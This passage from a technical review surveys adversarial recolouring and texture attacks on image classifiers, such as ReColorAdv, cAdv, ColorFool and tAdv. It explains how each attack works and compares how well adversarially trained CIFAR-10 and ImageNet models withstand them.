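| Grid | 25 × 25 × 25 | 16 × 32 × 32 |
| Number of grid points | 15,625 | 16,384 |
| Weight λ of the smoothness penalty | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the RGB limit, an orange pixel with levels (200, 100, 50) can become (175, 125, 75) or (225, 75, 25), both still orange or reddish. The limit is about three times the usual 8/255 for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10.

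The CIELUV limits for U and V are less certain. Laidlaw and Feizi give them as 3, and say they wanted tighter limits on hue and colourfulness than on brightness because people notice changes in brightness less. But their formula rescales U and V from a range of −100 to 100, where 0.06 corresponds to 12. If the attack follows that formula, it limits hue and colourfulness less tightly than brightness.

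The CIELUV grid has few points along its brightness axis because, with more, the attack sometimes gave light and dark versions of the same hue quite different colours. For instance, it turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

Even so, the map is very flexible. The CIELUV grid has 49,152 adjustable numbers, 16 times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, although only the grid points around colours in the image have any effect. If the RGB grid is evenly spaced, two colours that differ by 22 levels or more in any channel share no grid points. Only the smoothness penalty then discourages the attacker from moving those colours in different directions.

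### How the attack searches

The attacker looks for the map that minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f, x) + \lambda\, L_{\text{smooth}}(f)$$

while staying inside the per-channel limits. The first term is a margin loss. Writing x̃ for the recoloured image, y for the true class and g(x̃)ᵢ for the network's score for class i, it is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big( g(\tilde{x})_y - \max_{i \ne y} g(\tilde{x})_i,\; 0 \Big)$$

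This is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. Laidlaw and Feizi print the subtraction in the reverse order, which must be a mistake, since the loss would then be zero for every image the network classifies correctly.

The second term adds up the differences between the shifts at neighbouring grid points, where N(gⱼ) stands for the neighbours of grid point gⱼ:

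$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{g_j} \sum_{g_k \in N(g_j)} \big\|\,(f(g_j)-g_j) - (f(g_k)-g_k)\,\big\|_2$$

Laidlaw and Feizi replaced the strict smoothness condition with this penalty because they found the condition hard to enforce during the search. An attacker can therefore accept a rougher map if it brings the network closer to a mistake, as long as the map stays within the per-channel limit.

The search itself is a form of PGD:

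1. Recolour the image with the current map and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the new colours at the grid points.
3. Update those colours with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number separately, at a learning rate of 0.001.
4. Clip any shift that exceeds its channel's limit.
5. After the last iteration, return the recoloured image with the lowest loss found along the way.

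The attack needs the gradients of the model it is trying to fool, so all the results below come from white-box attacks.

### The first results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi tested a standard network, several adversarially trained ones and a TRADES model. These are their robust accuracies after 300 iterations:

| Model | Clean | ReColorAdv, RGB | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | Retained fraction, CIELUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
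| ResNet-32, standard | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 3% |
| ResNet-32, L-infinity-trained | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 60% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% | 70% |
| ResNet-32, trained on ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 52% |
| ResNet-32, trained on StAdv | 82.7% | 16.9% | 8.0% | 10% |

Both Lp-trained models keep more than half their correct answers under the CIELUV attack, although neither was trained on recoloured images. Not all adversarial training has this effect. The last row shows that training on StAdv, a spatial attack that moves pixels a short distance along a smooth flow field, gives little protection against recolouring.

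Oddly, training on ReColorAdv itself worked less well than training on L-infinity noise. I would not read much into this, because the training procedure was unusual.

Laidlaw and Feizi took a network that had already had standard training and trained it further on batches that were half clean and half attacked. The L-infinity model trained this way is a weak example of its kind, since it kept only 30.6% accuracy under L-infinity noise of 8/255, compared with 53.6% for the TRADES model. The TRADES model also has a different architecture, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead over the other models comes from TRADES training.

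Converting images to greyscale gives almost no protection against ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that converts every image first, and its accuracy under the CIELUV attack was 4.1%, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary network. A colour map can darken reds and lighten greens, and those changes remain in the greyscale image. ReColorAdv is therefore partly an attack on brightness, which may matter when comparing it with attacks that change only hue.

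### RGB against CIELUV

The standard network fails under both versions of the attack, but the colour space makes a large difference to the Lp-trained models. A claim that a model resists ReColorAdv is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which colour space was used. TRADES loses 3.1 points of accuracy under the RGB attack and 25.2 under the CIELUV attack, and the L-infinity-trained model loses 9.9 and 34.2 points respectively.

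Laidlaw and Feizi chose limits that allow a similar total amount of change in RGB and CIELUV, but CIELUV puts more of that change where people are less likely to notice it. In their example, the RGB attack leaves bright green patches, while the CIELUV attack gives a more natural picture. The CIELUV attack is the more useful test because it is both stronger and harder to see. Only the model trained on ReColorAdv did slightly worse under RGB than under CIELUV, probably because it was trained on CIELUV maps.

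They also tried other colour spaces on a standard network, but not on the Lp-trained ones. Accuracy fell to 8.2% in RGB, 4.4% in CIELUV, 2.6% in YPbPr (a video format that separates brightness from colour) and 2.1% in an approximation of HSV. Giving each channel its own curve, like the curves tool in photo-editing software, weakened the CIELUV attack and raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.4%, so some of the attack's strength evidently comes from treating a colour as a whole rather than channel by channel.

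### Tests on a single architecture

Two years later, Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the comparison using a ResNet-50 for every model. They used the original limit on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet-100, which matches the CIELUV setting.

| Dataset and training | Clean | ReColorAdv | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 86.8% | 54.5% | 63% |
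| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.9% | 60.6% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 85.0% | 53.5% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 65.0% | 70% |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 89.1% | 2.4% | 3% |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity | 81.7% | 37.5% | 46% |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 75.3% | 31.2% | 41% |
| ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 69.3% | 77% |

With the architecture held fixed, TRADES still beats ordinary L-infinity training on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points. As expected, training on ReColorAdv now beats both. It beats TRADES because its clean accuracy is higher, since both models keep almost the same fraction of their clean accuracy under attack.

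Training on ReColorAdv itself can achieve more than 65.0%. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the attack's limit during training and left the test unchanged, accuracy under attack rose to 81.2%, with 92.0% on clean images. The TRADES model comes close to the 65.0% result but is about 20 points below 81.2%.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried the doubled limit because their own defence had also outperformed the ReColorAdv-trained model. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) replaces the Lp ball in the Madry objective with all images within a certain LPIPS distance. One PAT model kept 71.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 without training on it. They suspected that exposure to a wider range of changes had helped, and the 81.2% result supports this explanation.

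The Lp-trained models retain much less accuracy on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, and there they score more than 30 points below the ReColorAdv-trained model. The recolouring limit is 0.06 on both datasets, but the L-infinity limit in the tests is 4/255 on ImageNet-100 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If training used the same limits, the L-infinity model for ImageNet-100 learned to resist smaller changes than the CIFAR-10 model did, but faced recolouring of the same size.

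Protection in the other direction is weak. The ReColorAdv-trained models kept 8.5% accuracy under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet-100.

### Results from 2025, and how much they vary

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied how to update a robust model when new attacks appear. Before updating their models, they tested them against ReColorAdv, again with a limit of 0.06 but with only 20 steps. They used WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and ResNet-18 for ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet).

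| Dataset and training | Clean | ReColorAdv | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 85.9% | 62.5% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255, second result | 85.5% | 56.3% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.2% | 44.9% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5, second result | 91.1% | 33.7% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | 93.6% | 67.5% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 33.2% | 54% |
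| CIFAR-100, L2 0.5 | 67.8% | 22.5% | 33% |
| ImageNette, L-infinity 8/255 | 82.5% | 71.6% | 87% |
| ImageNette, L2 1 | 90.2% | 49.2% | 55% |

L-infinity training does better than L2 training on all three datasets. The gap is much wider than the one-point gap Laidlaw and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where they used an L2 limit of 1 instead of 0.5. A larger L2 limit may give more protection against recolouring, though the networks and the number of attack steps also differ.

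Dai and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 results under ReColorAdv for what appears to be the same training recipe. The two differ by 6 points for L-infinity training and 11 for L2, and the paper gives no reason. The clean accuracies also differ slightly, which suggests that the networks were trained separately. Yet the L2 model's accuracy under L2 attacks is about 70% both times, and the L-infinity model's accuracy under L-infinity attacks is about 51% both times. Lp training seems to produce nearly the same Lp robustness each time, while resistance to recolouring depends partly on chance. If so, a difference of five or ten points between two single models is weak evidence that one training method is better.

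Small additions to Lp training can change the result even more. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between a network's class scores for the clean and the attacked image, which is close to what TRADES does. This raised the L2 model's accuracy under ReColorAdv from 44.9% to 65.5%, while its accuracy under L2 attacks stayed at about 70% and its clean accuracy fell by less than two points. A similar penalty using random Gaussian noise raised the L-infinity model's accuracy under ReColorAdv from 56.3% to 70.5% but lowered its accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 51.0% to 46.1%.

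None of these studies tests the models that currently lead RobustBench, such as those of Amini and colleagues. They also do not report ReColorAdv accuracies for Lp-trained models on the full ImageNet dataset.

### Adding noise to the recolouring

A colour map can make large changes but must change equal colours in the same way, while L-infinity noise makes small changes to each pixel independently. Combining them can produce images that neither could produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this for a simple case, a greyscale image with at least two pixels. The noise can change each pixel by up to ε₁, and the colour map multiplies every pixel by the same factor c, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, with ε₂ larger than ε₁. The result holds if some pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

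With a noise limit of 0.03 and a scaling limit of 0.1, the theorem applies to two pixels with values (0.5, 0.8) because the second is brighter than 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. Scaling both pixels by 0.9 gives (0.45, 0.72), and then adding 0.03 to the first gives (0.48, 0.72).

- Noise alone can't produce this image, because the second pixel has moved by 0.08.
- Scaling alone can't produce it either. The second pixel requires a factor of 0.9, which would put the first at 0.45.

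ReColorAdv's map is more flexible than a single factor and could send 0.5 to 0.48 and 0.8 to 0.72 by itself. But combining it with noise still allows changes that neither could make alone. If two pixels both start at 0.8, a map can lower them to 0.7 and noise can then raise the first to 0.73. A map alone can't give equal pixels different values, and noise of 0.03 alone can't move either pixel that far from 0.8.

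The theorem establishes that the attacker has more options, but doesn't establish that any of them fools a classifier. To test this, Laidlaw and Feizi applied the attacks one after another to each CIFAR-10 image and optimised all their parameters together. They recoloured the images in CIELUV and limited the noise to 8/255.

| Attack | Standard | L-infinity-trained | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 3.0% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
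| Noise | 0.0% | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| StAdv | 0.9% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| ReColorAdv and StAdv | 0.8% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| ReColorAdv and noise | 0.0% | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| StAdv and noise | 0.0% | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| All three | 0.0% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

Recolouring and noise together reduce the TRADES model's accuracy to 22.0%, whereas about 38% would remain if their effects were independent. Adding spatial warping lowers accuracy to 5.7%. The noise is no larger than L-infinity training usually covers, so the model's protection against it evidently weakens once the colours have changed.

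The stronger attack does not necessarily make images look much worse. When Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring with noise at various limits, the LPIPS distance from the original image rose only slightly and sometimes fell.

Training on combined attacks gave little robustness to them in these experiments. A ResNet-32 trained on recolouring and noise together kept 5.2% accuracy under that combination, compared with 22.0% for the TRADES model. One trained on all three attacks together kept 3.6% under all three. A combined attack has more parameters and needs more iterations to become strong, so training with it takes more computation. These networks were trained with the same half-clean procedure as the others, so their results may understate what training on combinations could achieve.

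### Why union accuracy is a different measure

Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under each of several separate attacks, can be higher than accuracy under a combined attack. The TRADES model classifies 84.4% of clean images correctly. ReColorAdv alone changes the result from correct to incorrect for 25.2% of all test images, and noise alone does so for 30.8%. Union accuracy is therefore at least 28.4%, its value if no image is in both groups. Accuracy under the combined attack is 22.0%, so at least 6% of the test images withstand recolouring and noise separately but not together.

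The union accuracies that Laidlaw and colleagues report for ImageNet-100 come from these separate results:

| Attack | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| L2 | 3.7% | 41.0% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% |
| StAdv | 4.6% | 22.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Union of all five | 0.5% | 12.3% |

The L-infinity-trained model is more accurate than the L2-trained model under recolouring but far less accurate on the union of attacks, because L2 and StAdv attacks defeat it almost completely. A low union accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is weak against recolouring. The L2-trained model's union accuracy is only about half its accuracy under StAdv, the single attack that damages it most, so different attacks must defeat it on different images.

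The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where the four attacks do not include JPEG. Union accuracy is 1.0% for L-infinity training, 4.0% for L2 training and 4.6% for TRADES, although all three models classify more than half of all images correctly under ReColorAdv. The best PAT models reach a union accuracy of 27.8% on CIFAR-10 and 32.5% on ImageNet-100.

Models also did much better on average than in the worst case in a broader benchmark, *MultiRobustBench*. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including ReColorAdv, at 20 strengths each. They scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. An L2 model trained with TRADES and a million synthetic images averaged 65.4, the second-highest average. In the worst case, no model scored above 3.3, and all did worse than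 random guessing. These scores combine all nine types, so they do not isolate the effect of recolouring, but the hardest attacks to resist were generally StAdv and elastic distortion, which move pixels instead of recolouring them.

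## Recolouring different parts of an image differently: cAdv and ColorFool

A single colour map has to change a grey car and the grey road under it in the same way. The cAdv attack, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), can recolour the road without changing the car. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) takes a simpler approach, drawing random colour shifts for separate regions. Both attacks fool standard ImageNet networks more than 80% of the time when the images are made against the network being tested. It is much less clear how far Lp training helps against these attacks than against ReColorAdv, because the tests on adversarially trained models used either images made to fool other models or models whose training differs from Madry training and TRADES.

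### How cAdv steers a colourisation network

cAdv relies on a colourisation network, which adds plausible colours to black-and-white photographs. Bhattad and colleagues used one by Richard Zhang and others that works in CIELAB and takes three inputs:

- the lightness channel of the photograph, X_L
- colour hints, X_ab, which give the colour of a few pixels
- a mask, M, which marks where those pixels are

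Normally a user supplies the hints, for instance to make a shirt red. In cAdv, an optimiser adjusts the hints and the mask until the classifier sees something else. With C for the colourisation network, F for the classifier, t for the class the attacker wants and J for the cross-entropy loss, the problem is

$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M;\, \theta)),\, t\big)$$

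The weights θ of the colourisation network stay fixed. The colours it produces tend to follow the outlines of objects and vary smoothly inside them, so even a large colour change can look natural.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing θ without supplying hints. This version was the easiest to optimise, but the colours looked wrong. They often matched the target class. For example, the whole picture had a green tint when the target was a golf cart, and a road turned blue when the target was a tench (a fish). The classifier evidently associates grass with golf carts and water with tench.

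### Clusters, entropy and the 50 hints

People notice a purple road sooner than a purple umbrella, so Bhattad and colleagues wanted to keep the colours that have few plausible alternatives. The colourisation network gives a probability for each possible colour at every pixel, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure it is:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The attack uses entropy, which is 0 if one colour has probability 1 and 1 bit if two colours each have probability 1/2.

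1. Blur the image's colour channels slightly and sort the pixels by colour into eight clusters, using the k-means algorithm.
2. Average the entropy over the pixels in each cluster.
3. Pick the k clusters with the lowest average.
4. Take 50 hints from places in those clusters, using the original colours.
5. Adjust the hints and mask together with the Adam optimiser. Stop when the classifier gives the target label and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one iteration to the next.

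The subscript in cAdv₄ is the number of clusters the hints come from. cAdv₁ takes hints from only one cluster, which leaves the attacker more freedom to change colours elsewhere, while cAdv₈ takes them from all eight and keeps the whole picture closer to its original colours. Bhattad and colleagues preferred four clusters and 50 hints. With 500 hints, the pictures often looked unrealistic because the optimiser had to fit the adversarial colours around too many fixed points.

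The entropy rule only sets cAdv's starting condition. The optimiser can alter any hint afterwards, although *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes cAdv as forcing the low-entropy clusters to stay unchanged.

### How this differs from a single colour map

Laidlaw and Feizi limited how far ReColorAdv can move each colour. cAdv has no such limit, and it can recolour two pixels of the same colour differently because its colourisation network also responds to what surrounds them. For cAdv₄, the largest change to any value in an image averages 0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 114/255), more than 28 times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

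These changes are still fairly hard to spot. Bhattad and colleagues showed online workers an original and an attacked image for three seconds and asked which was real. The workers chose the attacked image 47.3% of the time for cAdv₄ and 42.7% of the time for cAdv₁. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

The other difference is that ReColorAdv can lighten and darken colours, while cAdv keeps the original lightness channel and replaces only the colour. An experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits this. They made attacked images on a standard Inception-v3 network and tested them on a VGG-19 classifier that first converts every picture to greyscale. It got 26.7% of the clean images wrong, 34.4% of the ReColorAdv images and 27.8% of the cAdv images, so removing the colour removed nearly all of cAdv's effect.

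### The transfer test on ResNet-152

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on one adversarially trained model. They took correctly classified images from ten very different ImageNet classes and optimised the colours to make a standard ResNet-50 predict chosen target classes. They then tested the recoloured images on a standard ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one. The paper gives neither the norm nor the bound used to train the second model, so it is unclear whether that model is Lp-trained in the usual sense.

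| Variant | Standard ResNet-50 (attacked directly) | Standard ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv₁ | 100% | 12.06% | 11.62% |
| cAdv₂ | 99.89% | 17.39% | 19.4% |
| cAdv₄ | 99.83% | 14.13% | 12.5% |
| cAdv₈ | 99.81% | 6.52% | 10.04% |

Bhattad and colleagues call these figures misclassification rates, but the ResNet-50 column must count only images classified as the target class, not every wrong label. That column includes 1.20% for Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack, which they describe in the text as a targeted success rate. The two ResNet-152 columns probably follow the same rule, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

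If any error counts as a successful attack, the adversarially trained network still classified about 81% to 90% of the attacked images correctly. If the attack had to produce the attacker's chosen label, the network's accuracy could have been much lower, because an attempt to have an umbrella labelled as a pretzel would not count if the network called it a parachute.

The samples may also have been small. Three of the four rates for the standard ResNet-152 are exactly what 16, 13 and 6 images out of 92 would give, and two of the rates for the adversarially trained network match 14 and 9 out of 72. If those were the sample sizes, a gap of two or three points between the columns could easily be due to chance.

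The rate can't be converted into a white-box robust accuracy, whichever way it counts errors, because the attacker fitted the colours to ResNet-50 and never used the gradients of either ResNet-152. Most of the images also failed to fool the standard ResNet-152, which has no defence. When Bhattad and colleagues attacked three standard networks directly, cAdv succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on each, so a direct attack would very likely have worked on the standard ResNet-152 too. The low rates in this test therefore show that the colours transfer poorly from one network to another. A direct attack on the adversarially trained network might succeed on 20% of images or on nearly all of them.

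Averaged over the four variants, the rate is 12.5% for the standard ResNet-152 and 13.4% for the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training gave no visible protection against the transferred colours. It did help in the same test against tAdv, the texture attack from the same paper.

### ColorFool: random shifts for separate regions

ColorFool needs no gradients. A segmentation network first divides the image into regions such as wall, grass or person. Shamsabadi and colleagues singled out four kinds of region where people would notice an odd colour, and limited what the attack can do there:

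| Region | Allowed colours |
|---|---|
| Person | no change |
| Vegetation | between green and yellow |
| Sky and water | between green and blue |
| Everything else | any |

The attack then draws random shifts N^a and N^b for the two colour channels of CIELAB. On trial n of at most N, region S_k becomes

$$\dot{S}_k = \gamma(S_k) + \frac{n}{N}\,\big[\,0,\; N^a_k,\; N^b_k\,\big]^{\top}$$

where γ converts the region from RGB to CIELAB. The zero leaves lightness alone, and the factor n/N keeps the early shifts small. Halfway through the trials, a draw of +80 towards red and +60 towards yellow moves a grey wall by +40 and +30, which turns it a reddish orange. The attack stops at the first image that changes the classifier's label.

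ColorFool adds colour to grey surfaces, as Hosseini and Poovendran's saturation shift does. Its segmentation only restricts the attacker, because people must keep their colour and the sky must stay bluish or greenish.

### ColorFool on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network

Shamsabadi and colleagues ran ColorFool directly on a ResNet-110 trained in three ways. The first was ordinary training. The second used Prototype Conformity Loss, which keeps the internal features of each class together and apart from those of other classes. The third combined this loss with adversarial training on a mixture of clean images and images from the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), an L-infinity attack much like PGD. The attack success rates were:

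| Attack | Ordinary training | Prototype loss | Prototype loss and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 96.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 86.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| ColorFool, no protected regions | 99.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ColorFool | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

In this paper, the success rate is the share of all images whose predicted label the attack changes. A rate of 99.9% therefore means that robust accuracy is at most 0.1%.

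That is lower than any colour result for a Madry or TRADES model so far, but the network differs too much from those models to represent them well. Its training included clean images and an extra loss, and the paper gives no bound for the BIM images. Adding adversarial training to the prototype loss lowered BIM's success rate by only six more points, so the network was not very robust to L-infinity noise either. ColorFool's shifts can also cover the full range of both colour channels, which makes a success rate near 100% less surprising. Protecting regions made no difference to the success rate, but a segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs may not find those regions reliably in images of 32 by 32 pixels.

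Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing standard Lp training in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, although they used whole-image shifts. They trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on PGD images with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, then ran the hue and saturation attack with 100 random trials per image. The attack succeeded on 65.1% of images, compared with 62.2% for a standard ResNet-18. The PGD-trained network had 78.1% clean accuracy, so its robust accuracy was about 27% if the success rate excludes images it already got wrong and about 35% if it includes them. Both values lie between the 8.4% and 70.8% that earlier studies found for Madry-trained networks under whole-image shifts. Hosseini and Poovendran allowed ten times as many trials, which may explain part of the difference from their result.

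On ImageNet, ColorFool transfers fairly well to an adversarially trained network. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) generated adversarial images against a standard ResNet-50 and tested them on a ResNet-50 that others had retrained on BIM images. ColorFool and the hue and saturation attack each had a success rate above 50%, while DeepFool, which looks for the smallest L2 change, stayed below 20%. DeepFool's images are almost identical to the originals, so the retrained network's ordinary mistakes can explain less than 20 points of ColorFool's rate. The paper does not give the norm or bound used in the retraining. Attacking the retrained network directly would probably succeed more often.

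### Natural Color Fool and colour filters

Natural Color Fool (NCF), the attack that Yuan and colleagues built, borrows its colours from real photographs. They collected 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region, such as sky, mountain or car. The attack works in CIELAB:

1. Segment the image and draw one distribution at random for each kind of region in it.
2. Blend these distributions in proportion to the area of each region. This gives a target mean μ_H and covariance Σ_H for the colours of the whole picture.
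3. Compute the 3 × 3 matrix T that turns the image's own covariance Σ_x into the target.
4. Recolour every pixel x with T and the two means.
5. Repeat this for 50 random targets and keep the one that most misleads a substitute network, which the attacker can access.
6. Adjust the entries of T by up to 0.2 each, in 15 gradient steps, to mislead the substitute further.
7. Run the whole procedure ten times and keep the best result.

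In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top} = \Sigma_H$$

NCF applies the same T and the same means to every pixel, so it uses a single colour map, although the regions in the picture influence the choice of map. Unlike ReColorAdv, it sets no limit on how far a colour can move, and it can also change lightness. Most of its strength comes from the colour library. Images made on Inception-v3 raised a standard ResNet-50's error rate to about 48% with the full library and to 14.2% without it.

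Zhao, Liu and Larson's *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (ACE) uses a simpler map, with one curve per colour channel made of K straight pieces. The attacker sets Ωᵢ, the curve's rise over piece i. With four pieces of width 0.25, an input of 0.6 passes through two whole pieces and 40% of the third, so the output is Ω₁ + Ω₂ + 0.4Ω₃. If every rise is 0.25, the curve leaves colours unchanged and the output is also 0.6. Raising Ω₁ to 0.30 lifts the output to 0.65. ACE finds the rises by gradient descent, with a penalty for moving away from the curve that leaves colours unchanged. The same researchers' AdvCF attack, in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), also optimises the parameters of a colour filter.

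### Six colour attacks on the same ImageNet models

Yuan and colleagues made images with six attacks on a standard Inception-v3 and showed them to other networks. They report the share of 1,000 images that each network got wrong, including those it got wrong without an attack. Subtracting from 100% gives the accuracy under transferred attack:

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 B | ResNet-152 D | ResNeXt DA | Inception-v3, ensemble | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble |
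|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 80.2% | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 84.1% | 67.1% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| ACE | 84.5% | 63.7% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| cAdv | 79.2% | 57.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 79.7% | 84.9% |
| Hue and saturation | 63.5% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| ColorFool | 74.7% | 42.5% | 47.9% | 53.7% | 83.1% | 89.4% |
| NCF | 52.3% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 39.9% | 67.4% | 73.1% |

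ResNet-152 B, ResNet-152 D and ResNeXt DA come from work by Cihang Xie and others, who trained networks on adversarial images to withstand white-box attacks. Yuan and colleagues do not name the norm, but Xu and colleagues tested a network from the same work under L-infinity PGD, and it kept 42.6% accuracy when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label. These three are the models in the table most likely to be Lp-trained. The two ensemble networks were trained on adversarial images made on other networks, to resist transferred attacks, so their higher accuracies shouldn't count as evidence about Lp training. The average success rate of 48.1% that Yuan and colleagues report for NCF combines both groups with defences that only filter the image.

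Xie's networks have lower clean accuracy than the standard ResNet-50, so it is fairer to compare the fraction of clean accuracy that each keeps under attack. Under ReColorAdv, Xie's networks keep 94% to 95% and the standard network keeps 91%. But Xie's networks keep less than the standard network under cAdv (81% to 83% against 86%), NCF (50% to 55% against 57%) and especially ColorFool (60% to 67% against 81%).

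The adversarially trained networks have an advantage only under ReColorAdv, which strictly limits how far a colour can move. This agrees with the white-box results on CIFAR-10, where Lp training helped a great deal against ReColorAdv but did not help against large shifts of the whole image. However, the architectures differ, and a transferred attack can be weak for reasons unrelated to the target. cAdv fooled Inception-v3 itself on 99.8% of the images and ColorFool fooled it on 84.1%, yet ColorFool was more effective against the standard ResNet-50. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that random colours transfer better because the attacker doesn't fit them closely to one network. If so, cAdv could be more effective against Xie's networks in a direct attack than the table shows.

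## Changing texture and style

The second attack from Bhattad and colleagues, tAdv, adds some of the texture of another class to an image. For example, a lighthouse keeps its outline but picks up some of the surface pattern of a nautilus shell. In a transfer test, tAdv fooled an adversarially trained network much less often than a standard one. Attacks optimised directly on Lp-trained models are far more damaging. One that changes an image's style reduces the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 models to between 7% and 9%.

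### How tAdv transfers texture

tAdv measures texture with VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each layer of VGG19 has many channels, and each channel records how strongly one visual feature, such as a fine stripe, appears at each position. A Gram matrix shows which features occur together. For channel i of layer m and channel j of the next layer used, n, its entry is

$$G_{ij}^{m,n}(I) = \sum_p f^m_{i,p}(I)\;U\!f^n_{j,p}(I)$$

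Here f is the activation at position p, and U enlarges the coarser map of layer n to the size of layer m. If one channel has activations (1, 0, 2, 0) at four positions and the other has (1, 0, 1, 0), their matrix entry is 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both channels still gives 3, so the matrix keeps the texture and discards the layout.

Earlier texture-transfer methods compared channels within a single layer. Bhattad and colleagues compare adjacent layers because the images look more natural and the amount of texture is easier to control. With I_v for the image under attack, I_t for the image that supplies the texture and C for the number of channels in layer n, the attack minimises

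$$\alpha \sum_{(m,n)} \frac{1}{C^2} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\big\|G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v) - G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_t)\big\|^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)\big)} \;+\; \beta\, J\big(F(I_v),\, t\big)$$

The first term pulls the image's texture towards the source's. The second is the cross-entropy loss for the attacker's target class t. Its weight, β, is usually 0.001, while the first term's weight, α, is 250 or more.

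1. Pick a target class and find the image of that class closest to the victim image in feature space. This is the texture source.
2. Change the victim's pixels directly with 14 steps of L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves.
3. Stop there, or run up to three such rounds and stop early if the classifier's confidence in the target class exceeds 0.9.

The loss has no term that preserves the image's original content, so the attack runs for only a small number of steps to keep the image recognisable. Random texture sources also fool the classifier, but they leave visible artefacts. With the nearest source, the largest change to any value in an image averages 0.198 (about 50/255) at the weakest setting and 0.315 (about 80/255) at the strongest. Online workers mistook the attacked image for the real one 43.3% and 40.6% of the time, slightly less often than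 for cAdv₄.

The 99.61% success rate that Bhattad and colleagues report on a standard ResNet-50 with β at zero and α at 500 is probably a copying error. With β at zero, the loss contains nothing about the classifier, so the figure would suggest that changing texture alone is enough to move images into the target class. However, three of the four success rates for β = 0 are identical to those for β = 0.0001. Images made without any information about ResNet-50 should also fool a similar network about as often, and tAdv images rarely do.

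### The transfer test

Bhattad and colleagues optimised images against ResNet-50, then tested them on the same two ResNet-152 networks they had used for cAdv. As with cAdv, the rates probably count only images that received the attacker's chosen label.

| Texture weight α | Rounds | Standard ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 10.9% | 2.10% |
| 250 | 3 | 15.21% | 4.6% |
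| 1,000 | 1 | 19.12% | 5.59% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22.28% | 6.94% |

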